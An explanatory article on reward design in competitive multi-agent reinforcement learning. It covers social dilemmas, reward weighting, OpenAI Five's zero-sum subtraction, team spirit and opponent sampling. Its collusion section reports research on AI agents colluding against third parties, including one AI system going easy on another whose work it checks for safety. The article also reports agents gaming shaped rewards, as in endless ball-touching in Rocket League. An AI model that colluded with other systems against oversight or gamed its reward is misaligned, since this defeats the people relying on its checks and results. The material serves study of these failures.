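# Reward design for cooperation among competing agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

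## Competing agents, their rewards and the room for joint gain

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The designer decides which events earn each agent a reward and which other agents it trains against. These decisions matter especially when agents compete, because they determine whether the agents can gain anything from each other. When OpenAI built OpenAI Five, a system of five agents for the team video game Dota 2, it had to choose how much each agent should share in its teammates' rewards and how the opposing team's rewards should count.

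### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that choices that led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the agent's rewards over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. As γ goes from near 0 to near 1, the weight on later rewards grows from almost nothing to nearly that of the next reward.

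When several agents learn at once, each has its own policy and reward, and the environment responds to their combined actions. An agent's co-players are all the other agents in the same game, whether allies or rivals. Co-players make learning harder because each agent that improves its policy changes the environment the others face, a problem that *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes as non-stationarity. For example, if a car learns to pull out in front of cautious traffic, its policy no longer works well once the other cars become less cautious.

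### Zero-sum, cooperative and mixed-motive games

Game theory treats any such situation as a game and classifies games by how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so two players cannot make a joint gain. Chess is the usual example, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. Mixed-motive games fall between these two types, with players whose interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

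The kind of game can depend on the rewards alone. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a small foraging task in which robots collect items from a grid, and some items are too heavy for one robot. If every robot earns +1 whenever any robot collects an item, the game is fully cooperative. If only the robots that lifted the item earn a reward, the game becomes mixed-motive, even with the same map and moves, because each robot gains by reaching light items before the others but needs their help with heavy ones. Du and colleagues give a football example. Players who care only about winning will pass to whoever has the better shot. If players get a bonus per goal, some will shoot when they should pass. If the first player to score an own goal gets a much larger bonus, each player's interest directly opposes the team's.

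*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that pure conflict, as in chess and Go, hardly exists outside two-player games, since a third player usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. Even among two-player games with two actions per player, the great majority contain some common interest. By the paper's rough keyword count, however, 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

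The preference for two-player zero-sum games made sense because a player who follows an equilibrium policy (defined below) is guaranteed at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so the designer can ignore who the opponent will be. Other games offer no such guarantee, even when all the players want the same thing. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule for letting emergency vehicles pass (pull right) and another on the Indian rule (pull left). When the two copies shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training.

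### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most possible, given what the co-players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, as the prisoner's dilemma demonstrates. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the table gives the row player's reward first:

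| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other player cooperates, or 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other defects. Defection is therefore the best response to either choice, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Their combined reward is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both do. An outcome is positive-sum if it leaves the players together better off than another available outcome. Mutual cooperation is positive-sum in this sense, but players who each maximize their own reward will not reach it.

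The stag hunt poses a different difficulty. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone:

| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, a hunter earns 4 if both hunt stag, nothing for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare, whatever the partner does. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to hare would earn 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to stag would earn nothing. The better choice depends on how far a hunter can trust the partner to hunt stag. If the partner does so with probability p, stag earns 4p on average and hare earns 3, so stag is better only when p exceeds three quarters. The game also illustrates non-stationarity, because the value of hunting stag changes with the partner's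 behaviour even though the rules stay the same. Stag is worth 3.6 on average against a partner who hunts it nine times in ten, but only 2 against one who hunts it half the time.

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The prisoner's dilemma fits this definition exactly. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition that also includes the stag hunt. Under it, players must prefer joint cooperation both to joint defection and to cooperating alone, and must have at least one of two motives for defecting, greed or fear. Greed is present when defecting against cooperators earns more reward than cooperating with them, and fear is present when defecting against defectors earns more than cooperating with them. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives,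 while the stag hunt has only fear. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for fear, such as a reliable partner, does not address greed.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma changes the game even with the same rewards, because a policy can respond to the co-player's earlier moves. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Against it, a single defection gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the next round, when the defector has to accept 0 to restore cooperation. Defecting is therefore worse than cooperating if 3γ is greater than 2, that is, if the discount factor γ is above two thirds. Sufficiently patient selfish players can thus sustain cooperation, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the payoffs don't guarantee that learning agents will reach the better one.

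### Harvest and Cleanup

Researchers also study social dilemmas in small video games, where agents have to learn a long sequence of actions to cooperate rather than choose a single "cooperate" move. Two of these games, both played on a grid, recur in the literature.

In Harvest, players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick from a shared orchard, and apples grow back faster where more remain nearby. In *SocialJax* (2025), a software suite that includes the game, the chance of regrowth is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none, so a patch never recovers once players strip it bare.

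In Cleanup, apples are again worth 1 each, but they grow only while a separate river stays clean enough, and players earn nothing for cleaning it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), another collection of test games, explains that the cleaning action has a short reach, so a player must leave the orchard to use it while others keep picking apples.

Hughes and colleagues used five players, who could fine each other with a beam; the *Melting Pot* version of Cleanup has seven, and its beam removes a player from the game for 50 steps. To check that both games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate in Harvest by barring them from picking where apples were sparse, and forced some to defect in Cleanup by taking away their ability to clean. They compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators varied, and the results met their definition of a dilemma in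 both games.

### Counting a co-player's reward

The simplest way to change a game's motives is to let each player's reward include some of the other's. For two players i and j,

u_i = r_i + λ r_j

where r_i and r_j are the rewards the game itself hands out, u_i is the reward used to train player i, and λ is the reward weight. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, apply this formula, with λ between −1 and 1, to a negotiation game in which two players divide a set of books, hats and balls. At λ = 0 each player is selfish. At λ = 1 both players receive the total, so the game is fully cooperative. At λ = −1 each player loses whatever the other gains, and the game is zero-sum. The last claim holds for any game at all, since the two training rewards add up to (1 + λ)(r_i + r_j), which is zero when λ is −1.

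Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives:

| Outcome | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| One defects (defector first) | 5, −5 | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the zero-sum column, joint cooperation and joint defection are worth the same. Joint cooperation still adds 4 points to the total in the game, but the training signal no longer includes this gain, so agents cannot learn to pursue it. The incentive to defect also grows. A selfish player (λ = 0) gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, while at λ = −1 the gain is 5 in both cases. At λ = 1 cooperation is the better choice whatever the co-player does, so the switch from defection to cooperation must occur at some weight between 0 and 1.

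### Self-play

A learning agent also needs opponents. In self-play, these are current or past copies of itself. The same policy controls every player in the game. The training program records each player's actions and rewards and uses them to improve the policy, which then controls every player in the next round. The opponents get stronger as the agent does, without the need for human experts.

Self-play produced superhuman players of Go and chess. Liao and colleagues note that in certain two-player zero-sum games, self-play is theoretically guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, given a large enough model and enough computation. The guarantee does not extend to settings where agents must work with people. For example, copies of one agent can all settle on driving on the left and never crash, so they appear skilled until one of them meets a driver who keeps to the right. Researchers therefore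 use cross-play, which tests agents with partners or opponents from separate training runs.

### When cooperation is collusion

Joint gain for the agents can harm people outside the game. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are drivers at a junction, and cooperating means giving way in turn. Each earns 3 instead of 1, and traffic moves better. If the players are instead sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. The payoffs are the same, but the sellers' extra points come from customers paying more, and neither the payoff table nor the λ formula includes customers. Agents rewarded for finding joint gains will learn to fix prices as sellers, just as they learn to take turns as drivers, unless the designer accounts for the people outside the game.

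Collusion is cooperation between supposed rivals that harms a third party, such as a customer, or defeats the purpose of the contest. It can therefore occur even when there is no customer to harm. For example, if two teams of agents each earn reward for the gold they gather, they may both do best by leaving each other alone, which defeats the purpose of a match staged to train strong fighters.

Older definitions of collusion are stricter. According to Hammond and colleagues, "collusion" generally refers to secretive cooperation at others' expense, often in breach of a law or rule. They doubt that intent means much for a simple trading algorithm, and they use "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews a definition with three parts (secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at others'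 expense) and likewise shifts the emphasis to harm, as judged by the platform's operator rather than the agents. Harm is the more useful test for reward design because a designer can often find out who was harmed by a joint gain, while it is much harder to establish what a neural network intended.

Within one game, the same kind of agreement can be cooperation or collusion, depending on who it includes. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) puts four language-model agents into Cleanup and designates two as potential colluders and two as victims. In this game, cleaning the river makes apples grow for everyone, and a zap freezes a neighbouring player for five steps. The potential colluders can agree never to zap each other and to leave the cleaning to the victims. If all four agreed not to zap each other and to share the cleaning, they would be cooperating in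 the way Cleanup was built to study.

Deciding who counts as an affected party takes judgement and can be contentious. Two cars that coordinate smoothly may shut out a third that is trying to merge. Dafoe and colleagues accept that better cooperation can hurt those it excludes, but conjecture that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate do more good than harm, because the benefit to the cooperators is direct and the harm to outsiders is a side effect. That is plausible when nearly everyone is among the cooperators. It offers little reassurance when two sellers face a thousand customers, or when one AI system checks another's work for safety. Hammond and colleagues list such checks among the arrangements that depend on the systems not cooperating.

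## How OpenAI Five set rewards within and between teams

Each agent in OpenAI Five cooperated with four teammates and fought five rivals, and OpenAI used the reward to encourage both. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which trained from June 2018 to April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, with each player controlling one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, called the ancient. Heroes grow stronger by gathering gold and experience, for example by killing creeps, the weak computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base.

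Five copies of one neural network played the five heroes on a team. In 80% of training games, the same network also played the opposing team, and in the rest, an earlier version did. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the games that the human players abandoned.

### Points for events during the game

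OpenAI wanted the agents to win, but a game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes and takes some 20,000 decisions per hero. A single reward at the end gives a learning agent little indication of which decisions mattered. OpenAI therefore added rewards for events that experienced players generally consider good or bad, a practice known as reward shaping. These are some of the events in the final version:

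| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to none | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero concerned |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero concerned |
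| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Each second outside an assigned lane | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

The negative reward for killing an enemy hero offsets part of the reward from the large amount of gold and experience that a kill brings. The total reward for a kill remains positive.

OpenAI used the lane penalty to spread its heroes across the three paths, or lanes, that connect the bases. The heroes had been moving down one lane in a group of five and neglecting the resources on the other two. During training, OpenAI therefore assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and penalized it for leaving them. Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the assignments and found little benefit.

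Members of the OpenAI team chose the reward weights at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota and changed them only slightly afterwards. Heroes become so much more powerful during a game that most of the points come from its later stages, so training would have neglected the opening without a correction. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A thousand gold was worth 6 points at the start of a game, 3.6 after ten minutes and about 0.6 after 45.

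With these weights, a hero could still earn more reward from gold than from winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which uses a similar reward in a simpler strategy game, acknowledges this problem in both its own reward and OpenAI Five's. Agents in *Gym-μRTS* get 10 points for a win and 1 for each resource they harvest, so they can score more in a long game with a lot of harvesting than in a quick win.

### Subtracting the other team's reward

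Dota 2 is a zero-sum game because only one team can win, but the score in the table is not zero-sum. If all ten heroes keep to their own side of the map early in a game and gather 1,000 gold each, every hero earns 6 points, ignoring the time correction. The ten together earn 60, although neither team is any closer to winning. A hero also earns nothing for stopping an enemy from gathering gold, unless doing so brings some other reward. Two teams trained on this score could therefore learn to leave each other alone.

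OpenAI's remedy was zero-sum subtraction. dfarhi (2018), in *Dota Reward Function*, a note on the system's rewards posted on GitHub, gives it as one line of code, which amounts to

r_i = ρ_i − (mean reward of the five enemies)

where ρ_i is what hero i earned from the events in the table. If the heroes on one team earn A points in total and those on the other earn B, each hero on the first team loses B/5. The first team's new total is A − B and the second team's is B − A, so the ten rewards always add up to zero. In the gold-gathering example, each hero earns 6 − 6 = 0.

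The subtraction also rewards a team for disrupting its opponents. If a team keeps one enemy hero from picking up 1,000 gold, the enemies' average reward is 1.2 points lower, and each of the team's five heroes is 1.2 points better off. The subtraction rewards defence in the same way. Suppose destroying a certain tower is worth 2.25 points to each attacker. Each defender then loses 2.25 points if the tower falls, so the designer does not need a separate reward for defending it.

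In a post introducing the system, OpenAI (2018) explained that it subtracted the other team's average reward "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations", and dfarhi's note gives the same reason. Berner and colleagues argue that the reward should reflect the rules of the game, in which whatever helps one team must hurt the other. None of the three documents gives an example of a positive-sum situation that the agents found. OpenAI may have seen its teams farm gold side by side in an early experiment, or it may only have foreseen the possibility.

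Other projects provide better evidence of this risk. In *RL2*, Raman, Chillale and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Rocket League, a football game with cars, and rewarded them for touching the ball as well as for scoring. A game ended only when someone scored or 30 seconds passed without a touch. In some games, both agents just kept touching the ball to collect as much reward as possible.

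Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) report something similar from a team skating game in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*. When they did not penalise a team for its opponents' rewards, they found that self-play helped prevent the two opposing teams from collaborating. They do not describe the collaboration, so it is hard to judge how serious it was.

### The subtraction in two-player games

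With one player on each side, the mean reward of the enemies is the co-player's reward, so subtracting it is the same as setting the reward weight λ to −1. In the prisoner's dilemma, as worked out earlier, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Defection still dominates, but the players would no longer do better by both cooperating.

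The stag hunt changes more. In the original game, both hunting stag was an equilibrium, so a hunter who trusted the other to hunt stag would do the same. After the subtraction, each hunter gets 0 if both hunt stag or both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets −3 and the other gets 3. Hare is now the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so trust is no longer enough for cooperation.

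Subtracting the opposing team's average reward does no harm in Dota 2, because the two teams cannot share a victory. Both teams can gain by gathering gold peacefully only because the shaped reward counts gold, and the designer has no reason to preserve that shared gain. The subtraction would be a poor choice in a game where the designer wants both teams to gain.

### Rewarding only the result

A designer can also rule out joint gains between the teams by rewarding only the result of the game. Berner and colleagues tried this in a small-scale run. Because the only reward now came at the end of the game, they lengthened the period over which the agent counted future rewards, from 180 seconds to an hour. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scored 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points meant winning roughly 80% of games.

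The agent trained on game results alone reached a rating of 155, which surprised the researchers. A hand-written program that could defeat beginners but not amateurs scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254. The agent learned much more slowly than one trained with the full set of rewards. It seemed weaker at the start of games, when its decisions were furthest from any reward, but it had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

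OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in its earlier one-against-one version of the system. When the reward depended only on winning or losing, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while, and the agent reached 70 TrueSkill, compared with 90 for the best one-against-one agent.

More training may shrink this disadvantage. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports superhuman play in the strategy game Generals.io from a win/loss reward alone, with games of about 730 turns. In a smaller comparison, agents with intermediate rewards led by 150 Elo rating points after 24 hours, equivalent to winning about 70% of games, and by 90 points after 48 hours, equivalent to about 63%. An earlier system for the same game needed intermediate rewards to avoid an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, so the amount of training probably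 matters as much as the game.

Intermediate rewards saved OpenAI a great deal of computation in 2018. Subtracting the other team's average reward let OpenAI use them without rewarding both teams for playing peacefully.

### Team spirit

Subtracting the enemies' average reward accounts for the other team, but it doesn't determine how much weight a hero should give its teammates' rewards. Most of the points for gold, experience and staying alive go to individual heroes. If each hero maximises only its own points, it may take gold that a stronger teammate could use better, or avoid risking its life to save another hero.

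OpenAI controlled this with a number it called team spirit, τ, which is the share of a hero's reward that comes from the team's average:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Here ρ̄ is the mean of the five heroes' own rewards. At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the mean. Suppose one hero gains 1,000 gold, which gives a reward of 6, and its teammates gain nothing. At τ = 0 the hero gets all 6. At τ = 0.3 it gets 4.56 and each teammate gets 0.36. At τ = 1 all five get 1.2.

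Full sharing matches OpenAI's goal, since a team wins or loses together, but it makes learning harder. A hero's own action affects its reward only a fifth as much, and its four teammates' successes and mistakes change that reward regardless of what the hero did. A hero early in training that lands a good attack just as a teammate dies may receive a negative reward and learn to avoid attacking. Berner and colleagues found that low team spirit made the training signal less noisy at first, so each hero could learn to move and fight. They raised team spirit once the heroes were skilled enough for teamwork to matter.

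Moschopoulos, Lazaridis and colleagues (2023), in *Lucy-SKG*, reused team spirit in an agent for Rocket League. For that agent, *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) gives a formula that combines team spirit with the subtraction:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄ − ρ̄_enemy

In a game with five players a side, multiplying this out shows how much a hero counts one point earned by each player:

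| Team spirit τ | Earned by the hero itself | Earned by a teammate | Earned by an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

At τ = 1, a hero's reward counts a teammate's point as much as its own and subtracts an enemy's point with equal weight, so the reward weight λ is 1 towards teammates and −1 towards enemies. At τ = 0, teammates' points don't affect a hero's reward, but the hero still gains a little from every point it makes an enemy lose.

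The table also shows that the subtraction by itself removes joint gains between whole teams, but a pair of rival heroes can still gain together unless rewards within each team are fully shared. Suppose one hero on each team gains 6 points because the two have left each other alone, and the other eight heroes gain nothing. At τ = 0.3, each of the two ends up with 3.36 points and each of their teammates with −0.84. The ten rewards add up to zero, but the two rivals have profited at their teammates' expense. In general, if each of the two gains g, each keeps 0.8g(1 − τ), which reaches zero only when τ is 1. OpenAI's documents do not report that any heroes learned to leave a rival alone in this way.

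### How quickly to raise team spirit

OpenAI raised τ during training, but the values differ between documents and runs:

| Description or run | τ at the start | τ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, June 2018 | 0 | 1 |
| dfarhi's note, July 2018 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI Five, in the final paper | 0.3 | 1 |
| Rerun, 2019 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Rerun was a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the championship match, using the final version of the program. OpenAI began raising Rerun's team spirit after 13 days, at a TrueSkill of about 210. It planned to raise team spirit to 1, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five's skill before then and eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so fully shared reward was unnecessary for play at this level. The result doesn't establish that a team spirit of 0.8 is better than 1, because Rerun also avoided ten months of changes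 to the game, the network and the training settings.

Berner and colleagues tested team spirit directly only in early training, comparing how quickly runs with different fixed values of τ reached certain skill levels. Below a TrueSkill of 125, the run with τ = 0 learned fastest. Runs with τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 soon overtook it, and by a TrueSkill of 150 and 175 the best value was 0.5.

This fits the explanation that beginners need clear individual credit and more skilled players benefit from sharing rewards, but the evidence is thin. The runs lasted about a week, used an eighth of Rerun's batch size (the amount of game data behind each update), and stopped far below the championship version's rating of 254. OpenAI lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, although four repeats of the standard set-up differed by only about 2 points. OpenAI hypothesized that τ = 1 would be best later in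 training.

OpenAI also tried varying team spirit from game to game, hoping the agent would explore both selfish and selfless styles of play. For each game, the program picked one of four values at random and gave it to the agent as an input. After a short period, the developers decided that this was not helping and turned it off.

After the experiment, 128 numbers that had encoded the chosen value remained in the network. Much later, a team member discovered by accident that setting them all to zero improved the agent, which then won about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues think training never found this improvement because it raised the chance of winning but left the shaped reward roughly the same. If so, the shaped reward was still an imperfect substitute for winning, even in a very strong agent and with the subtraction in place.

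### The Divine Rapier problem

Rerun had a problem with the Divine Rapier that OpenAI Five did not have. The Rapier is a valuable item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. As Rerun's agents began to use it, their reward and TrueSkill dropped. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without the Rapier, TrueSkill continued to rise.

Berner and colleagues suspect that team spirit explains the difference. In the original run, they introduced the Rapier in November 2018, after τ had reached 1. Rerun had the item from the beginning, when τ was low. An item that can pass from one hero to another, or to the enemy, may make the rewards in a game much more variable. Training relies on a value function, the network's estimate of the reward still to come, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. If rewards vary too much, both the estimate and the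 judgement become unreliable.

The hypothesis is plausible, since sharing a team's rewards equally would cancel the effect of passing the item between teammates, though not the effect of losing it to the enemy. But the original agents had already trained for five months when they first encountered the Rapier, so the difference could come from greater skill or from greater team spirit. The paper reports no run that introduced the item early with τ = 1, which would help to separate the two explanations.

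### What OpenAI did not test

The largest gap is that Berner and colleagues report no ablation of the subtraction, meaning a run that leaves it out while everything else stays the same. They also report none for the time correction, and they set the formula for rewarding health once and never tuned it. They explain that experiments of this size were so expensive that they settled many details, including some large ones, from early investigations or for historical reasons. OpenAI Five's success therefore shows that a system with the subtraction can become superhuman, but not how much the subtraction contributed.

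Later systems adopted the idea anyway. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that plays one-against-one matches in a game of the same genre as Dota 2, using a zero-sum reward inspired by OpenAI's. Moschopoulos and colleagues list the opponents' mean reward among the reward terms for their Rocket League agent. They tested versions of the agent without several of its other components, but none without the subtraction or team spirit.

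The closest thing to an ablation comes from Roller Champions, a skating game in which two teams of three carry a ball around an oval track. A team that completes extra laps before shooting can score more points with one goal, but it risks losing its progress if the other team takes the ball. Iskander and colleagues gave all teammates the same reward, as with τ = 1, penalised them whenever the opponents earned a reward, and varied the size of the penalty.

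With the full penalty, which made the game zero-sum, the agents were cautious and defensive and never attempted goals worth several points. They probably avoided the risk because the penalty made losing the ball to the other team as bad as scoring was good. With half the penalty, they often attempted such goals and also defended well. With no penalty, they learned to score them very quickly but took longer to learn good defence.

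These descriptions are based on the points the agents scored and on watching them play. Iskander and colleagues do not report matches between the three versions, so the most cautious agents may still have been the hardest to beat. This mattered less to Ubisoft, which wanted opponents that people would enjoy playing against and could vary the difficulty by adjusting the penalty.

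## Strategy collapse and training against past versions

Even when the reward makes two teams true rivals, designers must still choose which opponents the teams train against. In self-play, an agent that trains only against its current copy always faces an opponent about as strong as itself, but may need only a narrow set of tactics to win. As it perfects those tactics, it can lose the ability to beat opponents who play differently, which Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse. To prevent this, they had OpenAI Five play a fifth of its training games against past versions of itself.

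### Rock-paper-scissors and fictitious play

Training can go wrong like this even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0. Suppose the first version of an agent always plays rock, and each new version is the best response to the one before. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors, the fourth plays rock again, and the cycle repeats. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so the win rate against the latest opponent is always 100%. But each version also loses every game to the one two steps before it.

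Fictitious play, a procedure that George Brown proposed in 1951, has the agent respond to the average of all past play instead. If past versions have played rock r times, paper p times and scissors s times, then playing once more against each of those moves would earn s − p with rock, r − s with paper and p − r with scissors. The agent picks the move with the highest total. If it starts with a single rock and switches whenever two moves tie, it plays as follows:

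| Rounds | Move | Rock, paper and scissors played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2–3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4–6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 |
| 7–9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 |
| 10–12 | Paper | 4, 5, 3 |

Before round 4, for example, rock would earn −2 while paper and scissors would both earn 1, so the agent switches from paper to scissors. It continues in runs of three, and the counts never differ by more than two. After 300 rounds they are 100, 101 and 99. The shares approach one third each, the game's only equilibrium. A player who mixes the moves equally earns 0 on average against anyone, while any other mix loses on average to some opponent. Against 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, always playing paper earns 0.1 per game.

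When an agent trains against its past versions, only the average of their strategies settles down. Each new version keeps rotating through the moves, so a designer who kept only the last one would still have an agent that always plays the same move. To keep the agent from being exploited, the designer can choose at random among all the versions or train a single network to imitate their average.

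Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. Later proofs cover games in which all players share the same reward, although the equilibrium need not be the best one. In other games, the averages can fail to converge. Lloyd Shapley's 1964 counterexample amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1 and a loser or a tied player gets 0. The game is not zero-sum because the players' rewards add up to 1 when someone wins and 0 when they tie. If the two players start with different moves, they never tie, but each combination of moves lasts longer than the one before, and the averages never converge. There is no general guarantee of convergence for games with three or more players either.

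### How OpenAI Five chose its past opponents

Dota 2 is close to a two-player zero-sum game when teammates share their rewards, so fictitious play is a reasonable model for it. But nobody can compute an exact best response to every past version of a Dota agent, so developers keep a pool of past versions and train the agent against opponents drawn from it.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) still uses the simplest arrangement, drawing the latest stored version with a set probability and otherwise choosing uniformly at random among the older ones. Raising that probability gives more practice against strong recent play but less variety.

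OpenAI used a more selective method for the 20% of games that OpenAI Five played against its pool. Every ten iterations of training, the program added the current agent. Each past version i had a score q_i, and the program drew it with a probability p_i proportional to exp(q_i), so a version one point ahead of another was about 2.7 times as likely to play. A new version entered with the highest score in the pool. If the past version won the game, its score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the past version's score fell:

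q_i ← q_i − η / (N p_i)

Here N is the number of versions in the pool and η is a constant that OpenAI set at 0.01. The rule phases out opponents that the agent can already beat and keeps those that are still hard to beat.

The division by p_i corrects for how often each opponent plays. Suppose the pool holds three versions, and the current agent beats all of them every time. Over 100 games against the pool, the expected results are:

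| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of playing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Games out of 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Points lost per defeat | 0.0056 | 0.0111 | 0.0333 |
| Total points lost | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

All three scores fall by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. With a flat penalty of 0.01 per defeat, A would lose nearly five times as many points as C only because it played more. Its share of the games would drop from 60% to about 53%, while C's would rise from 10% to about 14%, even though both are equally easy for the agent to beat.

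In general, if the current agent beats version i with probability w_i, the expected fall per pool game is

p_i × w_i × η / (N p_i) = η w_i / N

The probability of playing an opponent cancels out, so only the agent's win rate against that opponent matters. If the agent beat A just half the time, A would lose half a point over 300 pool games, while B and C would each lose a whole point. A's share of the games would then rise from 60% to about 71%.

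The correction makes the scores of rarely used opponents volatile. In a pool of 100, a version with a one in 10,000 chance of being selected loses a full point after a single defeat, which cuts that chance by almost two thirds. One unlucky game could therefore all but remove an opponent that the agent could not yet beat reliably.

Berner and colleagues found that the spread of the probabilities of facing each past version varied with how fast the agent was learning. While the agent improved quickly, old versions were too weak to be useful and their scores dropped very low. When progress slowed, the agent faced a wide range of past versions.

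OpenAI Five's games against the public were partly a test of whether unusual play could beat it consistently. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 won a total of 42 games. This is encouraging evidence against strategy collapse, but four days of human experimentation is a much weaker test than training a program to find its weaknesses.

### Windows, win rates and exploiters

In 2017, Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI used a simpler pool to train simulated wrestlers and other competing robots. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) describes the method with a single number, δ. If the pool holds M versions, ordered from oldest to newest, the program picks an opponent with equal probability from those between positions δM and M. At δ = 0 it uses the whole history, at δ = 0.5 the newer half, and at δ = 1 only the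 latest version. The method aims to train an agent that can beat random older versions of itself, which the cycling rock-paper-scissors player cannot do.

Choosing opponents uniformly at random from a growing pool of past versions favours early versions, because they are available for longer. If the pool gains one version per game and each game uses one opponent from it, then after 500 games the first version will have played almost seven times on average and the 250th 0.7 times. Early versions play almost at random, so many of these games may teach the agent little.

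Prioritised sampling, which Samvelyan (2024) covers in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, avoids this by choosing opponents according to the agent's win rate against them. One common rule chooses each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − w)², where w is the agent's win rate. If the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them. If the hardest opponents are so strong that the agent learns nothing from losing to them, the designer can use w(1 − w) instead, which favours evenly matched opponents. The shares are then 18%, 50% and 32%.

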